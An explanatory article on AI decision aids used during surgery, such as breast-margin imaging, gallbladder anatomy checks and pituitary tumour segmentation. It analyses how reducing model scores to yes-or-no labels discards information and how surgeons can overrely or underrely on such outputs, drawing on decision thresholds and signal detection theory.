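# Yes-or-no AI outputs in the operating room and surgeons' overreliance on them

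## Decisions during an operation and the AI systems that advise on them

AI systems that advise surgeons during an operation analyse an image, video or signal from the patient and return a result while the surgeon can still act on it. Some return a single answer, such as "suspicious" or "not suspicious". A typical setting is breast-conserving surgery, in which the surgeon removes a tumour with a rim of healthy tissue and leaves the rest of the breast in place. If cancer cells reach the edge of the removed tissue (a positive surgical margin), cancer may remain in the patient. A pathologist can check the margin under a microscope, but the tissue has to be prepared first and the report arrives days later. The surgeon has to decide within minutes, with the patient still under anaesthetic, whether to take another slice from the wall of the cavity. That slice may turn out to be healthy tissue,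 but the patient may need a second operation if the surgeon leaves it in place.

A radiologist who doubts an AI result can enlarge the scan, compare it with last year's or ask a colleague. A surgeon in mid-operation has much less opportunity to check, because time under anaesthetic is limited and both hands are usually holding instruments. Designers have turned to foot pedals and voice commands so that surgeons can call up a second opinion on a screen. The surgeon also cannot undo a cut. The pituitary gland, for instance, lies directly beneath the optic nerves and close to the carotid arteries, which supply the brain. Health officials quoted in TechSpot's *For the first time, AI guides surgeons through a brain tumor operation* (2026) say the margin for error there is about a millimetre, beyond which a mistake can cause blindness, stroke or death.

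Surgeons also often learn late, or never, whether a decision was right. The breast surgeon gets a pathology report, but if a surgeon leaves a patch of tissue alone because a display marked an artery underneath, nobody opens it afterwards to check for the artery. Serious mistakes are rare, too, which makes them hard to learn from. In gallbladder removal, the feared mistake is cutting the main bile duct. Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, put the rate of major bile duct injuries at 0.15 to 0.36 percent of keyhole gallbladder removals.

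Cosma and colleagues also cite an analysis of 252 such injuries that traced 97 percent of them to a visual illusion. Typically, the surgeon mistook the main duct for the cystic duct, the small side branch the operation is supposed to cut, and continued without noticing the mistake. Poor manual skill explained only a few of the cases. This is probably the best argument for having an AI system check the video too. It is also a reason for worry, because the surgeon who has misread the anatomy must also judge whether the AI has read it correctly.

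### What the systems show

Most of these systems compute a numerical score for the whole case or for each pixel of an image. The designers set a threshold, and the display shows the positive label for every score above it. A binary output shows the result as one of two labels and hides the score. It is the simplest kind of verdict, which here means any single answer shown without the evidence behind it. Current systems differ considerably in how much they show.

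| What the team sees | Example | Input | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two labels, or a mark | Check of the "critical view of safety" | Video from the camera in the abdomen | Small trials |
| Coloured zones on video | GoNoGoNet | Video from the camera in the abdomen | Research on recorded operations |
| A number with an alarm limit | Low-blood-pressure warning | Pressure curve from an artery | Commercial product |
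| A class, if confidence passes a cut-off | Tumour typing by DNA sequencing | Tumour tissue | Tested during operations |
| The position of an instrument | Stealth AXiS navigation | Scans and tracked instruments | FDA-approved, in hospital use |

The critical view of safety is a rule meant to prevent the bile duct illusion. Before cutting anything, the surgeon must clear the fat and scar tissue from a triangular area beside the gallbladder, free the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver bed, and confirm that two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder. Surgeons do not always achieve this view, and they disagree about when they have. An automatic check takes the video image and returns "achieved" or "not achieved". (Claire, an imaging device for breast margins, belongs to the same family: it marks spots on the removed tissue as suspicious.)

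One well-known version, DeepCVS, first outlines the anatomy and then judges from the outlines whether the surgeon has achieved the view (Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues, 2022, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Assistance for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*). The review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning approaches for patient safety in complex surgery* gives its balanced accuracy as 72 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of achieved views and the share of unachieved views that the system identifies correctly, so random guessing would score 50 percent.

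Published results for later systems are much better. The *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* lists two studies of 40 operations each. One found complete agreement between the AI and three surgeons who did not know its answers. The other found a sensitivity of 97 percent (the share of achieved views labelled "achieved") and a specificity of 100 percent (the share of unachieved views labelled "not achieved"). However, both studies included only planned operations, whereas surgeons are most likely to lose track of the anatomy when the gallbladder is badly inflamed.

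GoNoGoNet colours the live picture to show a "Go" zone, where dissection should be safe, and a "No-Go" zone. According to *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, the system's developers extracted ten frames from each of 290 videos from American and European hospitals. Three expert surgeons marked the safe and unsafe areas on every frame, and a fourth reviewed their work pixel by pixel. The Go zone lies close to the lower border of the gallbladder, and the No-Go zone lies deeper, towards the large ducts and vessels of the liver.

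No laboratory test can confirm that the tissue at a given pixel was safe to cut, so the model's ground truth is the opinion of the surgeons who marked the frames. This makes its errors hard to count. A later model of the same type found 82 percent of the area that experts had marked as Go, but only 48 percent of the area it coloured as Go lay inside the experts' zone. The second figure is more alarming for a surgeon, because just over half of the area the model marked as safe was tissue the experts had not called safe. Some of that tissue may have been harmless to cut and just outside the experts' boundary, but the figure does not show how much.

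Eureka, a system from a group of Japanese surgeons, has been used in operations on patients. It tints nerves green and connective tissue turquoise on live video, and the surgeon can keep the colours on or have them pulse. St Mark's Hospital in London is helping to evaluate it, according to London North West University Healthcare NHS Trust's *Eureka moment for surgeon*. Kapil Sahnan, the surgeon who used it there, told Sky News that work was still under way on how to "genuinely prove" an advantage (*Surgeons in UK use new tool powered by AI for first time*, 2026).

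A number with an alarm limit is more familiar in the operating room, where anaesthetists have worked with monitor alarms for decades. A newer kind of warning tries to predict low blood pressure. It condenses the shape of the pressure curve into an index between 0 and 100, and an alarm sounds when the index passes a set limit. In HYPE, a randomised trial with 60 patients, the time-weighted measure of low pressure, which combines its depth and duration, had a median of 0.10 mmHg with the warning and 0.44 mmHg without it. This evidence concerns anaesthetists, whose job differs from the surgeon's because they can check the alarm against a running measurement and respond with a drug whose effect wears off.

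AI can also help identify the type of a brain tumour during surgery. Tumour types differ in the pattern of small chemical marks (methyl groups) on their DNA. A sequencer can read enough of this pattern during the operation for a neural network to compare it with the patterns of known tumours. The result can change the surgical plan, since only some tumours justify a riskier attempt at complete removal.

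Sturgeon, a Dutch system of this kind, usually needs less than 40 minutes of sequencing. When its developers tried it during 25 operations, it gave a correct class in 18 and no diagnosis in the other seven, where its confidence stayed below the cut-off. A two-label display has no option to abstain. A faster method applies a neural network to laser images of fresh tissue instead of sequencing DNA. It identifies the tumour type within two and a half minutes, with 94.6 percent accuracy.

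Navigation systems track the tip of an instrument and show its position on the patient's scans, much as a phone shows a dot on a map. Albany Medical Center's *First to Use AI-Powered Surgical System to Refine Complex Brain Surgery* announced the hospital's use of Stealth AXiS, a platform with AI features that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in March 2026 for operations on the skull, ear, nose and throat. The position shown is a judgement, because the software has to match the scan to the patient's head. The cross on the screen looks equally sharp whether the match is good or bad. Incident reports about navigation in sinus surgery show why that matters.

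### The London operation

In May 2026, surgeons at the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery in London removed an 11 mm pituitary tumour from a 48-year-old man who was at risk of going blind. An AI system analysed the picture from the endoscope, a thin camera passed through his nose. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind* that the hospital trust described the procedure as the world's first successful AI-assisted operation "of its kind".

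In *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation*, Khan, Mao and colleagues (2026), who built and tested the system, cite an earlier use of AI in pituitary surgery that drew boxes around structures. They claim as new only a clinical series with outlines drawn pixel by pixel.

For that series, Khan and colleagues developed the model using 2,157 frames from operations on 110 patients. Its main target was the sella, the bony seat of the pituitary gland, which the surgeon has to open. In a test on 13 patients kept out of the training data, the model found 88 percent of the sella. It found 13.6 percent of the carotid arteries, which the surgeon must not touch, and nearly half of what it marked as artery was something else. The team then retrained the model on all 110 patients and brought it into the operating room.

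The team enrolled eight patients, but a start-up fault prevented use of the AI system in two operations, so it was used in six. In the first of the six, the model outlined only the sella, and part of its outline fell over a carotid artery, placing what the team called a "go-zone" on a "no-go" region. No injury resulted in any of the operations. The team added an outline for the arteries and kept enlarging the training data between sessions, and the results improved, though unevenly. In one later patient, who had already had two operations, the outlines were only partly correct.

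The outlines appeared on a second monitor, which stayed off until the surgeon pressed a foot pedal, and the normal picture remained untouched. A second pedal added a percentage, such as "Sella: 92%". The system computed it by averaging the model's probabilities over all the pixels it had classified as sella, and did the same separately for the arteries. Khan and colleagues warn that this percentage measures the model's confidence, not its accuracy. The average also excludes pixels that the model missed, so the percentage for an artery could be high even if most of the artery lay outside the outline.

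The six operations provide only limited evidence about reliance on AI. The team used the system as a training aid and deliberately not as decision support. According to the trial's registry entry, as reproduced by Syfrah (2026), they planned to place the display in front of trainees and nurses "rather than the lead surgeon". Four members of one surgical team used the system, and their trust in it was moderate, at 4.3 out of 7.

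No one involved claims a proven benefit. The Pituitary Foundation's account, which the operating surgeon co-wrote, states that there is no evidence yet of fewer complications. The patient charity brainstrust adds that one good outcome cannot show that the AI caused it.

An earlier experiment by the same group comes closer to testing the surgeons themselves. In *Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery*, Khan, Mao, Hudson and colleagues (2026) had 19 neurosurgeons remove simulated tumours with and without an AI overlay, at least two weeks apart. Average scores for technique rose from 17.3 without the overlay to 19.8 with it. The gain came from the 15 trainees, while the four experts did about as well either way. The surgeons also reported a higher workload with the overlay (26.4 points) than without it (22.3). The group left overreliance for later studies.

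### How much of this is routine

Navigation is routine and low-pressure warnings are on the market, but most software that interprets camera images is still research. *Surgical computer vision for intraoperative decision-support* (Buchanan, Connor and colleagues, 2026) found 113 studies of such software in general surgery up to June 2025. Only 13 had used it live in an operating room, the largest in 51 operations, and none of the 13 tested a map of safe and unsafe zones. For gallbladder surgery, Cosma and colleagues examined 39 reports in detail. Of these, 24 went no further than recorded material or testing on the developers' own data, six showed that live use was feasible, and one followed a system after its introduction. None of the reports showed fewer bile duct injuries.

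Five of the 13 live studies did not test how AI output affects surgeons, because the researchers hid it from the operating surgeon. Mascagni and colleagues did so when they ran their critical-view check during three gallbladder removals in Strasbourg in November 2021, so that a malfunction could not affect the patient. The precaution is sensible, but such a study measures only standalone performance, the accuracy of the algorithm by itself. Aided performance, the accuracy of the surgeon who uses it, may be better or worse, and one cannot infer it from the standalone figure. In *AI assistance in the operating room*, written for BJS Academy, the Strasbourg team called for a better understanding of how to present predictions to surgeons before anyone argues for clinical use.

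### Relying too much and too little

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. A surgeon with automation bias might look at an inflamed gallbladder, feel unsure which duct is which, see "critical view achieved" on the monitor and trust the label despite that doubt.

A surgeon who cuts the main bile duct because the system labelled it wrongly has made a commission error, which means acting on wrong automated advice. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, as when an anaesthetist stops checking the pressure curve because the alarm is silent and misses a fall in pressure. The design of the display can determine which kind of error a mistake is. If a surgeon closes the wound while cancer remains at a breast margin, that is an omission error if the device merely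 failed to mark the spot, but a commission error if the surgeon relied on a reading of "not suspicious".

Overreliance means following advice more than its accuracy warrants, and underreliance means following it less than its accuracy warrants. A surgeon who trusted a check with 72 percent balanced accuracy over a clear view of the anatomy would be overrelying on it. A breast surgeon who has seen several false alarms and now ignores every mark, including the correct ones, is underrelying. How often a surgeon agrees with the system does not by itself indicate either problem, because near-total agreement is appropriate when the system is nearly always right.

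But accuracy is an average over many patients. To rely on the advice to the right degree, the surgeon needs some clue as to whether the system is wrong about the current patient. In the first London case, the outline on the screen provided one, because a surgeon who knows where the carotid artery runs can see that an outline lying across it is wrong. Had the same model shown only the words "safe to open", the surgeon would have had nothing to compare with the anatomy. However, the overlay raised surgeons' workload in the simulator, and a busy surgeon may not study an outline any more closely than a word. Does hiding the evidence behind one label, then, change how well surgeons catch the system's mistakes?

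## How a model's score becomes a one-word verdict

Part of the answer lies in the software and does not depend on surgeons. The software discards information at several identifiable steps between the image and the word on the screen, and one can calculate how much that information was worth. Claire, an imaging device for breast margins, is a convenient example because its maker has described how the software works and the FDA has published its hits and misses at two settings. Claire shows the surgeon more than one label, so the calculation below uses a hypothetical version that shows only one.

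### From tissue to label

The surgical team lays the removed tissue on a glass window, and the device scans it with near-infrared light. The technique, optical coherence tomography, builds a picture from light much as ultrasound does from sound, and shows tissue to a depth of about 2 mm. Scanning each side of the specimen produces 200 to 900 cross-sections.

In *The Fusion of Wide Field Optical Coherence Tomography and AI*, Levy, Rempel and colleagues (2023), most of whom work for the manufacturer, Perimeter Medical Imaging AI, describe how the software produces its scores. It cuts every cross-section into about 30 overlapping patches, about 72,000 patches in all for a typical patient with six margins. A neural network then gives each patch a score between 0 and 1. The network learned from patches that experts had labelled "suspicious" or "non-suspicious", using the pathology report as the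 final authority, so a high score means that the patch resembles the suspicious ones.

The software then counts any patch that scores above a threshold as a detection. It drops detections that have no neighbour, because the cancers it looks for normally extend across adjacent patches, and joins the rest into clusters. Just one more step would label the whole margin "suspicious" if it contains any cluster and "not suspicious" otherwise.

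The Claire OCT system gives the surgeon locations and two grades of confidence instead of a one-word verdict, though it doesn't show the scores themselves. According to Perimeter Medical Imaging AI's *Claire OCT System User Manual* (2026), the surgeon can set the AI display to "ON", which uses a threshold of 0.75, "ON (Show Less)", which uses 0.925, or "OFF". A button on the screen has a green outline when there are no detections. It turns red when the screen shows all detections and orange when it shows only the most probable ones, and it gives their number. The button opens a page of small images, one per cluster, with a line separating the most probable findings from the rest. Blue lines mark the same spots on the scan.

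The step that Claire leaves out would discard useful information. The likelihood ratio of an output is how many times more probable that output is in diseased than in healthy cases. In the test by Levy and colleagues, a score above 0.75 had a likelihood ratio of 46 for a single patch, and a score above 0.925 had a ratio of 234. Both ratios are excellent, but a margin contains about 12,000 patches, so even a small error rate produces many false detections. At the lower threshold, healthy margins had 37 clusters on average and cancerous margins had 147. The number of clusters is much more informative than whether there are any, because most margins of both kinds have at least one.

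### Where the threshold should be

A surgeon either takes another slice of tissue or does not. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes the threshold as the link between evidence that comes in degrees and an all-or-nothing decision. Either the designers turn the model's scores into a yes or no in advance for every patient, or the surgeon does so for each patient during the operation.

The standard rule for doing it goes back almost fifty years to Pauker and Kassirer, and Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, retrace the derivation. Let p be the probability that there is cancer at the margin. Let B be the benefit of acting rightly, meaning how much better off a patient with cancer there is if the surgeon takes the slice. Let H be the harm of acting needlessly, meaning how much worse off a patient without cancer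 there is. Compared with leaving the tissue alone, taking the slice has an expected gain of

p × B − (1 − p) × H

This is greater than zero when

p > H / (H + B)

If harm and benefit are equally large, the surgeon should act when the probability is above 50 percent. If the benefit is 16 times the harm, the threshold is 1/17, or about 6 percent.

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, apply the rule to ADNEX, a model that estimates before an operation how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. They score each outcome by the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe harm. A needless operation scores 5, a missed cancer 95 and a detected cancer 15, because some patients do badly even when doctors find the cancer early. So H is 5, B is 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or 6 percent.

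At that threshold, ADNEX catches 98 percent of cancers and wrongly flags 39 percent of benign tumours. A threshold of 31 percent would minimise the total number of errors in the same data. The model would flag only 15 percent of benign tumours, but it would miss 12 percent of cancers instead of 2 percent. Minimising total errors treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, which, as Wynants and colleagues point out, is rarely appropriate.

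Any fixed threshold implies a single ratio of harm to benefit, even if the designers never chose one deliberately. During an operation, that ratio can change within a centimetre. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing a remnant of cancer has a benefit of 20 units wherever it lies, while removing healthy tissue does 1 unit of harm in fat and 10 units beside a nerve. The surgeon should then cut when the probability of cancer is above 1/21 (about 5 percent) in fat, or above 10/30 (about 33 percent) beside the nerve. If the probability is 20 percent in both places, the surgeon should cut in the fat but not beside the nerve. A display with a 5 percent threshold would show "suspicious" for both.

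In the extreme case, B is zero. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2026) for Claire mentions ten margins where the surgeon had reached skin or fascia (a sheet of connective tissue) and had nothing more to remove. The formula then gives a threshold of 100 percent, so no output from the device could have justified a cut.

The same problem exists outside surgery. *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* criticises developers for tuning their algorithms to a national referral threshold of 3 percent, although the harms of investigation and the benefits of treatment differ between cancers.

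Levy and colleagues chose Claire's two thresholds by comparing statistical measures, not by a calculation of this kind. They found that no single threshold did well on every measure, so they chose one that misses little and another that raises fewer false alarms. That is a sensible compromise, but a surgeon can't tell from it whether a particular slice is worth taking.

A score of 0.75 also doesn't mean a 75 percent probability of cancer. The formula works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the event occurs. In the developers' test, only 41 percent of the patches that scored above 0.75 were cancerous, whereas with good calibration at least 75 percent would have been. On complete scans, where cancerous patches are much rarer, the figure was below 1 percent. Simply displaying Claire's raw scores would therefore be a mistake, because a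 surgeon who took 0.8 to mean 80 percent would be worse informed than one who saw only a coloured mark.

### What a single label would lose

The FDA summary gives the standalone accuracy of Claire's algorithm on 1,830 margins from the trial that led to the device's approval. Pathologists found cancer at 120 of these margins and none at the other 1,710. With the threshold at 0.75, the algorithm flags 106 of the diseased margins and 1,283 of the healthy ones, for a sensitivity of 88 percent and a specificity of 25 percent. At 0.925, it flags 54 diseased margins and 518 healthy ones, for a sensitivity of 45 percent and a specificity of 70 percent.

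In these counts, a margin is "flagged" if it contains any marked cluster. The FDA stresses that this is not the intended use of the device, since the surgeon is supposed to inspect each mark on the image and decide whether it looks like cancer. The counting rule is useful here because a yes-or-no version of Claire would follow exactly the same rule.

The two settings together sort the margins into three bands, assuming that every margin flagged at the higher setting is also flagged at the lower one. That should hold, because two neighbouring patches that score above 0.925 also score above 0.75. The likelihood ratio for each band is the share of all diseased margins that fall in it divided by the share of all healthy margins that fall in it. For the top band, that is 54/120 divided by 518/1,710, or 1.49.

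| Output for the margin | Diseased (of 120) | Healthy (of 1,710) | Likelihood ratio | A surgeon who starts at 30% should move to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at 0.925 | 54 | 518 | 1.49 | 39% |
| Flagged at 0.75 only | 52 | 765 | 0.97 | 29% |
| Not flagged | 14 | 427 | 0.47 | 17% |
| Single label at 0.75: "suspicious" | 106 | 1,283 | 1.18 | 34% |
| Single label at 0.75: "not suspicious" | 14 | 427 | 0.47 | 17% |

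The last column is for a surgeon who already has some reason to worry, perhaps from the feel of the tissue, and puts the chance of cancer at 30 percent, compared with an average of under 7 percent in this data. A probability of 30 percent means odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio, 1.49, gives updated odds of 0.64, which is a probability of 39 percent.

With three bands, the surgeon's estimate can end up at 39, 29 or 17 percent, but the single label allows only 34 or 17 percent. The label "suspicious" combines the top band, which should increase the surgeon's concern, with the middle band, which should leave it about the same. Nearly six in ten flagged margins are in the middle band, and for those patients the label raises the surgeon's concern even though the underlying scores don't support an increase.

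A change of a few percentage points matters only if it changes what the surgeon does, which depends on the surgeon's own threshold, H/(H+B). The label and the bands can lead to different decisions when that threshold is between 29 and 39 percent. Below that range they lead to the same decisions, and above it neither would persuade this surgeon to cut.

Suppose a needed slice does twice as much good as a needless one does harm, so the surgeon should cut when the chance of cancer is above 33 percent. Take 100 margins that each have a 30 percent chance of cancer, and count the harm of one needless slice as one unit. A surgeon who sees the bands cuts only in the top band, for a net gain of 5.8 units. A surgeon who sees the label cuts at every flagged margin and gains only 0.5 units, because the needless slices in the middle band cancel nearly all of the benefit.

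However, with a model this weak, the choice between a label and a finer display makes little practical difference. A perfect test would gain 60 units on the same 100 margins, and even the surgeon who sees the bands gains less than a tenth of that. The example is also close to the worst case for the label.

These figures are less precise than they look. Only 52 diseased margins are in the middle band, too few to distinguish a likelihood ratio of 0.97 from one slightly above 1. Pathologists examine less than 1 percent of the removed tissue's volume, so some of the "healthy" margins that the algorithm flagged may have contained cancer, and the algorithm may be somewhat better than it appears. But the update from 30 percent assumes that the surgeon's suspicion and the algorithm's score are independent evidence. If both come from the same visible lump, the surgeon's estimate should change less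 than the table indicates.

### When the loss matters

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) shows that merging or scrambling a signal's values without knowing the truth about the case never makes the signal more useful to an ideal decision-maker, whatever the decision and its costs. For example, anyone who has a model's score and knows the threshold can work out the yes-or-no label, so they can do whatever they would have done with the label alone, and sometimes something better.

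Blackwell (1953) noted in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that when there are only two possible states, such as cancer and no cancer, the comparison depends on two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. With the single label at 0.75, the surgeon gets false alarms at 75 percent of healthy margins and misses at 12 percent of diseased ones. With the bands, the surgeon can choose between those error rates and a second pair, 30 percent false alarms and 55 percent misses.

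The ranking does not seem to depend on a precise starting probability, such as 30 percent, which surgeons may seldom have in mind. *Blackwell without Priors* (2025) develops a purely empirical version of the theory, and any signal that is more informative in Blackwell's sense is also more informative in that version.

A yes-or-no label is never more useful than the score behind it, but it can be just as useful if the designers' threshold fits the decision and the surgeon knows nothing that the model lacks. A surgeon who saw the score would then compare it with the same threshold and reach the same answer. *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* states formally that, for a well-calibrated model, a cut at the right threshold gives the highest expected utility.

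Surgeons usually have information that the model lacks, such as how the tissue felt or what the mammogram showed. Two surgeons might agree that they should cut when the probability of cancer is above 33 percent, but one starts at 30 percent and the other, who has felt a hard nodule, starts at 50 percent. The first should cut only if Claire flags the margin at 0.925. The second should cut if it flags the margin at 0.75, since even a score in the middle band leaves the probability at 49 percent. They have the same values and the same device but need different thresholds, so no single label can serve both. This is a good argument for a switch like "Show Less".

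Reducing a score to a yes-or-no label loses more information when the model is more accurate. ADNEX separates malignant from benign tumours much better than Claire's any-cluster rule separates margins. Calculated from the accuracy figures that Wynants and colleagues report, the likelihood ratio is about 7.6 for an ADNEX risk above 50 percent and about 0.76 for a risk between 6 and 50 percent. With the threshold at 6 percent, both get the same label. A doctor who starts with a 30 percent estimate of malignancy should raise it to about 77 percent in the first case and lower it to about 25 percent in the second, but the label alone leads to 52 percent in both. For Claire, the corresponding estimates were 39 and 29 percent.

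A strong, well-calibrated model that shows "suspicious" for every score above 0.5 shows the same word for 0.51 and 0.99. Nearly half of the alarms at 0.51 are false, compared with one in a hundred at 0.99. Suppose the surgeon has seen a reassuring finding that is five times as common in healthy tissue as in cancer. If the score was 0.51, that finding should lower the probability of cancer to 17 percent, and the surgeon would often be right to overrule the model. If the score was 0.99, the probability is still 95 percent, and overruling the model would probably be a serious mistake.

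A surgeon who sees only "suspicious" cannot tell these two patients apart. A surgeon who always defers to the label will rely too much on the model in the first case, and one who always trusts the reassuring finding will rely on it too little in the second. Even a rational surgeon could make both errors, because the display doesn't show which alarms are doubtful. Better models don't remove this problem, because although they produce fewer doubtful cases, the label hides more when one occurs.

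Blackwell's result shows that the score contains at least as much information as the label, but not that a surgeon can use that information while operating. It assumes ideal decision-makers, who read a number instantly and never misjudge it. Real surgeons have little time, and whether people use scores well has to be tested by experiment. Wynants and colleagues generally favour showing the risk itself, but accept that groups tied to a recommended action make decisions easier in emergencies, when there is no time to deliberate. Parts of an operation also leave no time to deliberate.

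### What else the label leaves out

A score is itself a summary, so a display that included it could still omit much of what the surgeon needs, most obviously location. A margin may be several centimetres across. If one label covers all of it, the surgeon knows that something looks wrong but not where to cut, and cannot check whether the software has reacted to a duct, a fold or a tumour. Claire addresses this by marking locations with blue lines. The manufacturer's manual gives the AI the job of flagging every possible concern and calls the surgeon the "specificity engine", the part of the team that rejects false alarms. Because three-quarters of healthy margins are marked, rejecting false alarms is most of the work, and a surgeon could not do it from a label alone.

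Two labels also leave no room for alternative diagnoses. ADNEX calculates separate risks for a benign tumour and for four classes of malignant ones, and a display that shows only "malignant" discards the distinction among the four. Claire's network itself has only two classes, but breast tissue can also contain abnormal growths that are neither normal nor cancer. In atypical ductal hyperplasia, for example, the cells lining a milk duct multiply and look unusual. Levy and colleagues included patients with such findings because they make the scans hard to interpret. The network must still assign each patch to one of its two classes, and the surgeon cannot tell from the result when the tissue belongs in neither.

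The label can also hide poor image quality, because "Not suspicious" can mean either that the software examined the tissue well and found nothing or that it had little to examine. Perimeter Medical Imaging AI warns that weak suction can leave gaps between the tissue and the glass and so impair the AI's output. It also warns against sparse scans, in which the cross-sections are far apart. The software marks a region only if the suspicious feature appears in several cross-sections, so it may not mark a small cancer in a sparse scan. If it finds nothing else, the button has the same green outline as after a careful scan of healthy tissue. The scan density appears beneath the image, but the surgeon has to notice it and remember why it matters.

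The most dangerous omission may be a warning that a case is unfamiliar. A network of this kind scores any image, including images unlike anything in its training data, and those scores can be wrong without being low or borderline. Only four of the 151 patients whose scans Levy and colleagues used to develop the network had invasive lobular cancer, a type that starts in the milk-producing glands, and none of the 29 test patients had it. The manual accordingly rules out the device for patients whose primary diagnosis is lobular cancer. That protects patients who are correctly diagnosed before the operation, but if the biopsy found one type of cancer and the margin contains another, a green outline would not alert the surgeon.

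## How people combine a verdict with their own judgement

Surgeons have usually formed some view of the tissue before they read "suspicious" on a screen. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions from uncertain evidence, describes how they should combine that view with the AI's verdict. It also provides a way to measure overreliance.

### How far a verdict should move the surgeon

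The theory reduces everything the surgeon knows about a piece of tissue to one value, such as how abnormal it looks and feels. Cancerous tissue tends to have higher values than healthy tissue, but the ranges overlap. In the simplest version, the values for each kind of tissue form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the centres of the curves, written d′, measures how well the surgeon can tell the two kinds of tissue apart. If d′ is 0, the surgeon is guessing, and if it is 3, an unbiased surgeon would be right 93 percent of the time. The surgeon chooses a cut-off and acts when a value is above it.

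Where the cut-off belongs depends on how strong the surgeon's own evidence has to be. Let β be the smallest likelihood ratio at which that evidence justifies acting. With p, H and B as before (the starting probability of cancer, the harm of acting needlessly and the benefit of acting rightly),

β = (1 − p)/p × H/B

A verdict from an independent system multiplies the odds of cancer by the verdict's likelihood ratio, LR. The surgeon therefore needs less evidence of their own after a positive label and more after a negative one. On a logarithmic scale this is a subtraction:

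ln β (with the verdict) = ln β (alone) − ln LR

Dividing ln β by d′ gives the cut-off itself, measured from the midpoint between the two curves.

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, work through a case in which the person and the aid each have a d′ of 1. A needless action does half as much harm as a needed one does good, and half of all cases are diseased. Working alone, the person should set the cut-off at −0.69. The aid gives an alert in 79 percent of diseased cases and 42 percent of healthy ones, so an alert has a likelihood ratio of 1.87 (logarithm 0.63) and no alert has a ratio of 0.37 (logarithm −1.01). The person should therefore lower the cut-off to −1.32 after an alert and raise it to 0.31 when there is no alert.

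The gap between those two cut-offs, about 1.63 in ln β, is the warranted effect of the aid. Meyer and Kuchar divide the gap a person actually shows by the warranted one. A ratio of 1 means the person gives the aid the weight it deserves. Someone whose cut-offs are −2.3 after an alert and 1.0 after silence has a ratio of about 2 and is overrelying on the aid. Someone whose cut-offs are −1.0 after an alert and −0.2 after silence has a ratio of about 0.5 and is underrelying on it.

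Research on AI advice usually defines overreliance and underreliance differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice, case by case. Overreliance defined this way is easier to count, but it includes errors that people could not have avoided. In Meyer and Kuchar's example, a person with perfectly placed cut-offs still acts on about four in five of the healthy cases that trigger a false alert. These are commission errors, and a case-by-case count would classify them all as overreliance, even though the person used the aid as well as anyone could.

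In the same model, the pair performs worse when the aid gives only a label (an alert or silence) instead of its full score. Two detectors that each have a d′ of 1 could reach a joint d′ of 1.41 with the full score, but at best about 1.3 with the label, which loses roughly a quarter of the gain from working together. If the aid has a d′ of 2 and the person a d′ of 1, the joint figure could be 2.24 with the full score, but is about 2.06 with the label. Since the aid alone reaches 2, the label removes most of what the person could have added. Misjudging the aid's ability also matters more when the two differ in ability. A person who overtrusts a poor aid may do worse than they would alone, and one who undertrusts an excellent aid may do worse than the aid alone.

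### When the person and the model make the same mistakes

All of this assumes that the surgeon and the AI make errors independently. If both judge the same image and are misled by the same features, the verdict deserves less weight than its published accuracy suggests. The relevant likelihood ratio is the one for cases that the surgeon would judge to look like this one.

In an invented example, a system marks 80 percent of cancers and 20 percent of healthy tissue, so a mark has a likelihood ratio of 4. Scar tissue misleads both the system and the surgeon. Among patches that already look suspicious to the surgeon, the system marks 90 percent of the cancers but also 60 percent of the healthy ones. For these patches, a mark has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and the warranted shift in log odds falls from 1.39 (ln 4) to 0.41 (ln 1.5). The absence of a mark has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 (10/40),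 the same as for all tissue. In this example, being misled by the same tissue removes most of the value of the system's agreement with the surgeon without reducing the value of its disagreement.

A model that exactly reproduced the surgeon's impression should be given no weight. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) treats the two sources as imperfectly correlated because otherwise one would be redundant. Meyer and Kuchar expect some correlation to be common in practice and warn that their estimates of the benefit are therefore probably too high.

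Surgical systems probably differ a good deal in how often they make the same mistakes as the surgeon. GoNoGoNet learned from zones surgeons had drawn on ordinary operating video, so it may well be wrong about the same anatomy as the surgeon watching that video. Claire's near-infrared scan and the DNA sequencing behind Sturgeon detect things the surgeon can't see. A surgeon who treats agreement from a video model as an independent second opinion may be overrelying on it, even if they know how often the model is right.

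### What people do in the laboratory

People usually move their cut-off in the right direction, but not far enough. Across three experiments in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) showed 113 volunteers images made of random blue and orange dots and asked which colour dominated. For some of the images, an aid that was right 93 percent of the time gave its answer just before the image appeared. Averaged over the two colours, the volunteers were right about 84 percent of the time alone and about 90 percent with the aid, so they would have done better to copy it. Their cut-offs moved roughly half as far as they should have under the model, a ratio of about 0.5 on Meyer and Kuchar's scale.

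The older experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review gave similar results with other tasks, such as finding the longest line in a display. But in a simulated factory, some participants kept responding to a warning light that bore no relation to the state of the machinery. People seem to underrely on good aids and overrely on useless ones, because their behaviour varies less than the quality of the aid.

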